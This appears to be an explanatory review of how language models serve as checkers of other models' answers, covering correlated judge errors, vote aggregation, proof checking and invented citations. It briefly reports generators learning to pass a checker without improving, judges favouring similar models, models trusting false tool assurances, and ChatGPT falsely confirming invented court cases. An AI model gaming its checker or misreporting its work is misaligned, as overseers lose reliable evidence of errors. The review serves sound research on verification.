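Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% correct,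 compared with 41%).

This extends the worry about self-preference from a model's own text to text from any similar model. But the judge's score combines right and wrong answers, so a higher score could come partly from fewer false rejections. A study of false acceptance would have to count the wrong answers separately, as Jin and colleagues did. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not establish causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

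The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This trend appeared when 130 models were sorted into five groups by accuracy and models from different developers were compared within each group. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes.

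### Nine judges and about two votes

If one checker may share the generator's errors, a developer could ask several and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 people had judged the relationship, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority's.

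How much a vote helps depends on the correlation between judges' errors, written φ. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two judges always err on the same items. Averaging the errors of *k* independent judges divides their variance by *k*. If each pair of judges has correlation φ, averaging divides it only by

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models had an average φ of 0.391, so their effective number of votes is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18. More judges of the same kind would add very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

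The same correlation can be used to estimate how often a single checker errs where another model has erred. On average, the models departed from the human majority on about 32% of the items. If two judges both err at that rate and φ is 0.391, the second errs on 0.32 + 0.391 × 0.68, or about 59%, of the items that the first gets wrong. This percentage is the first of the two shares that determine false acceptance.

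The nine-model panel's vote matched the majority of the human annotators on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model did so on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer without an answer key would not know which model was best. All nine models agreed on 319 items, but 29 of those verdicts (9%) were wrong.

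Mixing models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

Part of this deficit may come from how errors are defined. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If 52 of 100 people say one sentence follows from another and 48 say it does not, nine models that give the minority answer all count as wrong, though they may only have read the sentence literally. Such items produce correlated "errors" even though the models' shared answer is not false.

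But ambiguity cannot fully explain the models' shared errors. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the test specifies the correct choice, they were worth 1.99.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence because the human panels were simulated, with each vote drawn at random from the item's 100 labels. Two simulated annotators could both find an item hard, but they could not share a habit of misreading certain kinds of sentence, as two real people might. The finding that panels of ten simulated annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes may therefore overstate how much more independently people err.

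*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between models' forecasting errors, but its measure exaggerates their similarity. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast is enough to make the errors correlated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 will have errors that correlate at 0.75. The models did better than random numbers, so they may well share biases, but the 0.77 is not good evidence that they do.

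### Errors that a second checker catches

Models still share only some of their errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B shared just 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, though Llama was five times as large and may have known more of the answers. This result covers one pair of models in one direction, so it doesn't establish a typical rate, but it does show that one model can consistently make an error that another doesn't share.

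Checkers can also transfer well from one generator's errors to another's. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers into which Qwen3-32B had inserted false statements. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the errors instead, the detectors' F1 scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average on the first of three tasks, and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two. One detector also found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 authentic reviews, though it had a false rejection rate of 22%.

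This result is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions than it might seem, because a model that inserts a false statement on request need not tend to accept it as true. The detectors evidently did not depend on Qwen's writing style, but detecting errors that Qwen makes unprompted is the harder test.

*HALLMARK*, by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), tested how well twelve language models could find false references, some of which had been written by one of those models, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false references in the main public set, the seventh-best result, so having written some of them did not obviously hurt its performance. But the researchers made most of the false references by altering real ones, so this score could hide a weakness at catching references that GPT-5.1 invented.

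### Why the estimates differ

The figures in these studies range from 9.6% to 79% partly because they measure different things. The 9.6% is the share of one model's repeated errors that another model also repeats. The 60% from Helm is a share of the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. The 79% is Jin and colleagues' estimate of how often a model repeats or stays close to its own error when it answers again, averaged over their models and datasets.

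The number of possible answers also affects how often two models make the same error. With four options, two models that err at random pick the same wrong one a third of the time. We can correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The result is (60 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or about 40%, on Helm and (42.3 − 12.7) ÷ (100 − 12.7), or about 34%, on Hugging Face. The gap between the two leaderboards therefore mostly comes from the number of options.

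Open-ended questions leave even more room for models to disagree. Two models that guess a composer's birth year will rarely pick the same wrong one, so a second model should catch most wrong guesses. But the training text leads many models to repeat the same popular myth, even when many other answers are possible. The multiple-choice format may also cause some agreement. When Bradley gave GPT-4o the options without the question, it still strongly preferred some of them, so two models might choose the same wrong option because of how it looks next to the others.

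Two models will share more errors when some items are harder than others, even if the models have learned nothing in common. Kohli estimated this effect by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which lowered the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, therefore explains little of the correlation. However, the shuffling would not account for sentence pairs that are easy for people but hard for language models.

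Jin and colleagues' models were also much weaker than current chatbots. The evidence on leading models is less direct. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on whether they apply a concept the same way when writing and when judging. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. The more consistent models also tended to reproduce more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark performance.

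Consistency helps a model check its own work only when the model is right. A consistent model that is wrong about when a symptom is urgent will give bad advice and then approve it. The pattern is an association across ten models, and Mancoridis and Hitzig measured agreement between a model's two roles, not how often a model accepts wrong answers, so the size of the effect on a checker is unknown.

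Better models will make fewer errors, but the answers a checker accepts may not become more reliable if models share more of the errors that remain, as Goel and colleagues' trend suggests. Suppose a new generator gets 5% of its answers wrong instead of 10%, but the checker now accepts 50% of wrong answers instead of 20%, and still rejects 10% of correct ones. Then 2.8% of the accepted answers would be wrong, up from 2.4%.

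## How to make a checker's errors differ from the generator's

To catch more of the generator's errors, a developer can change the checking procedure, the models that do the checking, or the data those models learn from. For some claims, an ordinary program can do the checking instead. Changing the procedure is often easiest because it needs no second model.

### Solving the question again

One simple change is to have the model solve the question again in a new conversation, where it can't see the first answer. The checker accepts the first answer only if the second one matches.

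A good reason to hide the generator's answer from the checker is that models readily agree with an answer they can see. Jin and colleagues took 255 medical-image questions on which the Phi-4 model had two competing answers and showed it each answer in turn. It accepted both answers on 187 of the questions. On 68 of the 255, the two answers were "yes" and "no", and it accepted both 63 times.

Hiding the answer removes that influence, but in 79.0% of cases the models still repeated their original error or stayed close to it. As a checker, this procedure passed about 90% of the wrong answers on average and about 95% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished the two. When the researchers instead asked the model whether the answer was correct, it passed 73% of the wrong answers.

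### Testing what separates two answers

Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, uses a second answer to decide what to look for in the image. It re-examines only answers that the model has already accepted, such as a statement that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung.

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that there is air around the lung.
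2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them. Fluid looks white on an X-ray and air looks black, so it asks whether the area beside the lung is white or black.
3. In another new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the area is black.
4. The model receives this report and the two answers in random order, without learning which came first, and picks the answer that the report supports. It picks air, so the checker withdraws its acceptance of fluid.

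If the model had reported a white area in step 3, the first answer would have stood even though the second disagreed, because the second answer does not count as a vote.

MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from about 71% to 45% in the paper's results by model, or from 73% to 40% in its results by dataset. The two averages should match but do not, so the paper reports a lead of 14.6 percentage points over the best competing method in one place and gives figures that imply 19.4 in another. False rejection, calculated from the same results, roughly doubled from 16–19% to 36–38%.

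The paper gives both error rates directly for one dataset, PMC-VQA. The last column of the table applies them to a generator that gets 10% of its answers wrong.

| Check | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 72% | 15% | 8.6% |
| The same, then solving again and rejecting if the answers differ | 65% | 19% | 8.1% |
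| MirageCheck | 40% | 31% | 6.1% |

The improvement is real, since rejecting more answers at random would have left the last column unchanged. But the user loses nearly a third of the right answers, and each check averages about nine requests to the model. Jin and colleagues also compared MirageCheck with a majority vote over nine plain checks. On the same cases, the vote had a false acceptance rate of 76%, against 56% for MirageCheck. The vote was a weak baseline, though, because they had the model always choose its most probable token, so the nine votes would have been nearly identical.

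A further experiment suggests that the method works because it gives the checker evidence that decides between the possible answers, rather than just more evidence. Five models received one coordinate of the centre of a marked region and judged whether the centre lay to one side of the image's midline. The coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. The other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, lowered it to 44%.

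The 57% also shows that these models often failed to give the right verdict even when they had a number that settled the question. A stronger model might use the procedure better, but the study covers only small open models. On MedXpert-QA, one of the five datasets, MirageCheck discriminated no better than the plain question.

The method also needs something outside the model's memory to check against, such as an X-ray. For a composer's birth year, the model could only draw on its memory a second time. A text version would need a document or a calculation in place of the image.

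### Choosing and combining judges

A second model can catch errors that the first repeats, as the probes on two models showed, but whether it comes from a different company is a poor guide to which model to add. When Kohli reduced the nine-judge panel to the best judge from each of its seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Removing a single judge from the full panel raised its accuracy in six of the nine cases, including by 1.3 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was removed. Testing candidates on questions with known answers is a better guide, because it measures how often each one fails where the generator fails.

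How the votes are combined also matters. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, three judges are each right 80% of the time, and two of them always vote alike. The pair votes "false" and the third judge votes "true". The pair's votes count as only one, so the odds in favour of "false" are 4 ÷ 4, or even. Treating all three judges as independent would wrongly give odds of 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1.

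A majority vote makes this mistake whenever judges share errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for it with a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets:

score = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". The weight aⱼ applies to judge j's vote, and bⱼₖ adjusts the score when judges j and k both vote "yes". The verdict is "yes" if the score is at least zero. A program estimates the weights from the votes alone by repeatedly guessing the right answers and refitting the weights to those guesses.

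The researchers tried this with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote that assumes independence | Formula with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is this comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is this news summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

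The last task is the closest to hallucination, and there even the best method was wrong on about a third of the summaries.

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that standard methods recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli measured the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of simulated independent judges, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of it. On the main task, weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from items with known answers. A method that accounted for correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

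The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The two stable methods that Kohli tested assume that judges err independently, and in Balasubramanian and colleagues' results, the vote that makes the same assumption also gained only 1 to 3 points. The papers do disagree about whether a better method is possible. Kohli argues that no weighting can get a third independent vote out of judges worth about two independent votes. That argument is sound for averages, but a rule can also use the pattern of agreement among the judges.

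Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Each judge votes "yes" half the time, whatever the truth, so a single vote carries no information. But when the right answer is "yes", most of the judges vote the same way, whether for "yes" or for "no", and when it is "no", they split about evenly. Taking the majority vote is therefore no better than chance, but a rule that answers "yes" whenever the judges mostly agree becomes almost perfect as their number grows.

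Real judges will behave less neatly. The formula with pairs can help if the pattern of agreement depends on the right answer and there are enough items to learn it from. Six judges form 15 pairs and nine form 36, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. No such rule can help when the judges are unanimous and wrong, because its only input is the votes. It returns the same verdict every time it gets the same unanimous vote, so it cannot pick out the wrong verdicts among those on which Kohli's judges all agreed.

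It is also unclear whether the combined verdict beats the best single judge. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their formula with other ways of voting, while on three of Kohli's four datasets the best single judge beat every stable method of combining votes. Neither study tested its methods on the other's data.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and biases the judges share, such as favoring long answers. Separating the two reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. At best, an error rate of 20% would fall to about 15%. Kohli expects this approach to run into the same limit but did not test this.

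### Training the checker, and training against it

Training on labelled errors is the most direct way to teach a checker what it has been missing, and the theorem on learning from true statements alone explains why such errors matter. The labels need to come from a source other than the generator or a model much like it, because either would label the generator's misconceptions as true. The errors should also be ones the generator makes, since a training set of randomly altered dates may not include the myths it repeats.

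A good checker is also useful for training the generator, but this use gradually makes it a weaker test. Suppose a generator gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the checker flags 80 of them. The developer then trains the generator to avoid answers that the checker flags. If this removes 60 of the 80 errors that the checker catches and none of the 20 that it misses, 40 errors remain, and the checker passes half of them. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 50%, although the checker has not changed.

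Users are still better off in this example, with 40 errors instead of 100. But if the generator learns to make errors in forms that the checker accepts, the checker's results will show steady progress while more errors reach the user. Motwani and colleagues saw something similar when their story-writing model's scores rose but its stories did not consistently improve.

A weaker form of the problem appears even without training, when a model revises its answer in response to a checker's verdicts. In Jin and colleagues' five-round test, the plain check approved a wrong answer at least once for 88% of the questions the model first got wrong. With MirageCheck, this fell to 43%. MirageCheck stopped the feedback from lowering accuracy but corrected few errors. For one model, MedGemma, wrong approvals became more common on three of the five datasets.

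A developer can limit the damage by keeping one checker out of training and using it only for tests. That checker should not be closely related to the one used in training, or the generator may have learned to get past both. After each round of training, people need to label a fresh sample of the generator's answers, because the old false acceptance rate was measured on errors the generator may no longer make.

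### Programs that have learned nothing

Checking with an ordinary program avoids shared misconceptions altogether, but it works only for some questions. A database of court decisions can show that a cited case does not exist. A calculator can redo a sum, and running a piece of code shows whether it crashes.

Running code can still miss errors that come from the parts somebody has to choose, such as the tests. Suppose a customer asks for a discount on orders "over £50", and a model writes code that also gives it on orders of exactly £50. If the same model writes the tests, it may well include one that expects the discount at £50. The code will pass that test because both follow the model's misreading of the request.

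The strictest programs of this kind check mathematical proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks this. A language model can write the proof, but unless the kernel has a bug, it will reject an invalid proof, however fluent the writing. Lean also rejects proofs with gaps, even those a mathematician could fill in a minute, so an informal proof usually needs much more detail before Lean will accept it.

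On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with code that a proof checker could verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI corrected 14 more within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

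A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long page of algebra, but that kind of mistake stops a formal proof from going through. The three withdrawn papers therefore probably lacked a complete formal proof, as most of the papers did. Alternatively, their code may have covered only other parts of the argument, or a formal definition may have contained the same mistake.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

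The main limit of proof checkers such as Lean is that they confirm a proof establishes the formal statement, but can't check whether that statement is what the mathematician meant. If a definition is slightly wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

This can be hard to notice. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they cannot be negative, so a statement that uses subtraction may be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make any conclusion true. A theorem about every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist.

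People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is much of the method's appeal. In advanced fields, though, the definitions can be long, and only a few specialists may be able to judge them. Leaving this step to a language model brings back the problem of shared errors. If a model misunderstands an open problem, it may write the same misunderstanding into both the paper and the Lean code, and a similar model may approve the translation.

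### Models that trust a tool's assurances

Developers often let a language model read a program's output and give the final verdict, so the result depends on whether the model notices when the program is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with static analysers, programs that examine code without running it. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations judged whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable. Each function came in two versions, one with a security flaw and one patched.

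The code stayed the same while the analyser's notes changed. Some notes were true. Others gave false assurance, such as saying that line 12 checked a value when it did not, or raised a false alarm by saying that a check was missing when the code contained it. The model could have detected either kind of false note by reading the function.

False assurances did the most harm. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes but 64% when the notes falsely described the same operations as safe. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. With deepseek-chat, they raised the share of patched functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check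 and find it.

An assurance gives the model no such reason to look. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually detect a false assurance but often did not do so unless asked. Qwen-plus, by contrast, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and on the first set of functions the false assurances hardly affected its verdicts.

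A checker that trusts a false assurance can accept faulty code. Telling the model to be careful did not reliably prevent this. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain was only 8 points and could have been chance. Checking every note against the code in a separate call, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted, worked better. In a test on unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

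The false notes were artificial, so the study does not show how often a real analyser would mislead a model. Showing two of the DeepSeek configurations all of the analyser's correct notes raised their accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

The message "Lean has verified this theorem" is also an assurance. Liu and Gao did not test mathematics, but if models respond to this message as they do to other assurances, a checker that reads it may approve the paper without asking whether Lean verified the right statement. It would be safer to use Lean to check whether the proof is valid and have somebody compare the formal statement with the original problem before seeing Lean's result.

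## What a checker's verdict is worth in use

How far a reader should trust a single flag depends on both the checker's error rates and how common errors are in the text. How much the flag helps depends on what the reader does next. Invented citations are a good example, because someone can usually look up whether a cited work exists.

### Invented cases in court

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger sued over a knee injury, and his lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it said yes. When the court ordered copies, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks,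 2026) quotes the judge's reason: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The lawyer had relied on ChatGPT to check its own output, though a search of court records would have exposed the problem.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doubts that the problem is a major one.

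The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. But it fell in both the second and third quarters, which is some evidence of improvement.

Penalties vary a lot. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a Californian lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. Getting caught does not always lead to better checking. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

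### Invented references in research papers

Invented references have become more common in research papers too, but estimates of how common they are vary widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines three language-technology conferences, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives yearly rates for the same three. The table also includes two machine-learning conferences. The figure for NeurIPS comes from an audit cited in *HALLMARK* (Kim and colleagues), and the figure for ICLR comes from *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026).

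| Papers | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Language-technology conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Sample of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 20% |

Part of the spread comes from differences between fields, between submissions and accepted papers, and between definitions of a hallucinated reference. These figures are also shares of papers, while a checker judges individual references. The *Lancet* study found 4,046 fabricated citations among 125.6 million, or one in 31,000. That is a minimum, because the researchers did not measure how many their method missed.

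A poor checker can produce an alarming estimate through its own errors alone. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The checking program had extracted references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. This made the lookups fail, and the program counted each failure as a hallucination. None of the 939 citations it had flagged turned out to be fabricated.

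When İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven were in two papers. Nine mixed details of real works with invented details, and two of these nine had the correct identifier of a real paper, so a program that only looked up the identifier would have passed them. No one else independently checked his verdicts, but the faults in the first audit are well documented.

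### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of references are invented, and a checker catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. In 1,000 references, it flags 17 of the 20 invented ones and 49 of the 980 real ones. Only 17 of the 66 flags, or about one in four, are correct.

In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds that a flag is correct = (invented ÷ real) × (share of invented flagged ÷ share of real flagged)

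Here that is (2 ÷ 98) × (85 ÷ 5), or about 0.35 correct flags for each false one. The second factor belongs to the checker. The first depends on where somebody uses it, and it can change the result completely:

| Share of references that are invented | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.14%, İlter's estimate for survey papers | 2% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 18%, references written by GPT-4 in a 2023 test | 79% |
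| 55%, references written by GPT-3.5 in the same test | 95% |

The same checker can therefore be very useful to somebody who has just asked a chatbot for references and nearly useless to the editor of a careful journal. When only 2% of references are invented, an acceptance is much more likely to be right than a flag. Only 3 of the 934 accepted references are invented, but that is mostly because 98% of the references were real before the checker saw them.

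False flags also add up within a paper. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of real references and its mistakes are independent, a paper with 50 real references has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of at least one false flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly all honest papers of this length.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in computing education papers. Conservative manual checks confirmed that 30 of 464 candidate references, about 6%, were hallucinated. The manual work was worthwhile because it showed that the confirmed count at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

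### How well models spot bad references

*HALLMARK* provides measured error rates. Of its 2,526 references, 1,036 are real, mostly from machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the false ones by altering real references, for example by swapping the authors. Language models wrote others, the researchers designed some to evade particular checks, and 108 came from documented incidents. An audit found that 52 references labelled false were real papers.

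The table gives results for some of the checkers on the main public set. The language models worked from memory. Bibtex-updater is an ordinary program that searches bibliographic databases. The team that developed the benchmark developed this program alongside it, so its result probably makes it look better than it is.

| Checker | False references caught | False rejection rate | Correct flags if 2% are false |
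|---|---|---|---|
| Bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many false references as Claude Opus 4.7, but it also flags most of the real ones. The exact rates depend on the prompt. In a sample of 150 references, a terser prompt lowered GPT-5.1's false rejection rate from 58% to 21%, but the model also caught fewer of the false references.

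The false references that were hardest to catch cited real papers but gave the wrong authors or changed a word or two of the title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". GPT-5.1 caught 45% of those with the wrong authors and 58% of those with altered titles. It caught every reference with an invented conference or placeholder authors such as "John Doe".

References written by a language model were also harder to catch than altered ones. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the altered references and 66% of the model-written ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 94% and 72%. GPT-5.1 had written most of the model-written references, but difficulty catching its own errors probably doesn't explain its lower rate, because DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell by slightly more.

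However, the models tend to miss the same false references. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 54 of the 606 false references and Qwen3-235B missed about 85. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 8 of the same references, but they both missed 30. Some of the overlap may be because some references are harder to check, but whatever the cause, a user can expect Qwen to miss more than half of the false references that DeepSeek misses.

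On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false rejection rate rose to 76%, and most of the other models also flagged far more real papers, apparently because the papers were unfamiliar to them. Two Claude models did not get noticeably worse. Nearly every model flagged almost all biomedical papers from 2026, usually because the date seemed to be in the future.

Even with up to five database lookups, GPT-5.1 still rejected 48% of the real references, though it caught 97% of the false ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and no database covers everything. Kim and colleagues tested different rules on the same results from three databases. Flagging references missing from at least one database rejected 73% of the real ones. Flagging only those missing from all three rejected 5% of the real ones but caught just 25% of the false ones, because an altered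 reference often keeps a title that appears in the databases.

### A second check, and the cost of a miss

A slower second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose a second checker examines the 66 flagged references from the earlier example, confirming 90% of the invented ones and wrongly confirming 10% of the real ones. About 15 correct flags and 5 false ones remain, so three in four are now correct. The second checker has to examine only 66 references instead of 1,000. However, the two checks together miss nearly 5 invented references, compared with 3 for the first check alone.

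This works only if the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. If it searches the same incomplete database and so wrongly confirms half of the flags on real references, about 15 correct flags and 25 false ones remain, so fewer than four in ten are correct.

*HALLMARK* tests another arrangement, in which the second checker handles only the references that the first could not decide on. Bibtex-updater decided 882 of 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run searches. Together they caught 99% of the false references with a false rejection rate of 3.7%, counting anything still undecided as flagged. If 2% of references were false, about a third of the flags would be correct. This result probably also overstates the checkers' accuracy, because it relies on bibtex-updater.

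More false alarms are acceptable when a missed error has serious consequences. In a set of 1,000 references, 20 of them false, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 18 of the false ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 10. But Opus would also raise about 100 more false alarms, so each additional catch would require about 13 more lookups, or roughly an hour's work at five minutes each. A lawyer who faces a $5,000 penalty should be willing to spend that hour. The organisers of a large conference may not have the time, since Kim and colleagues estimate that they might have half a million references to check.

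They recommend a checker with a low false rejection rate when false references are rare and reviewers have little time. They recommend one that catches more false references when these are common, as when authors check their own drafts, or when a miss would have serious consequences and people will review the flags. For papers from the past 12 months, they found no tool reliable unless the prompt stated the model's training cutoff, and even that helped some models much more than others. They want a person to examine every flag before anyone acts on it, because a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author.

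The choice of checker also depends on what counts as false. About a quarter of *HALLMARK*'s false references describe a real work inaccurately, for instance by naming the wrong conference. A copy-editor wants to find these errors, but under the 2026 guidance for ICML, another machine-learning conference, a wrong venue is not a hallucination. If flags on such references count as false accusations, bibtex-updater does better alone than combined with Claude.

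### What readers do with a verdict

Even a correct verdict helps only if the reader uses it well. In 2024 Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested this with 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact checks by ChatGPT, which labelled 90% of the false headlines as false. Its verdicts still did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks written by people did.

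ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain verdicts help to explain this. Participants became less likely to believe true headlines that it had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain. The second finding rests on at most two headlines, since ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false ones correctly. Correct verdicts had some benefit, because participants were more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled true.

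Expressing doubt can also help. In another 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Doubt may have helped here because readers still received an answer they could question, whereas a bare "unsure" about a headline gives them nothing to check. A citation checker needs separate labels for "I found no record" and "the search failed", or readers may take either one as evidence of fabrication.

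Checkers can save time as well. Chenglei Si and colleagues, also in 2024, had 80 people check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those with explanations were faster. But people tended to follow explanations even when they were wrong, and seeing both explanations and passages was no better than seeing passages alone.

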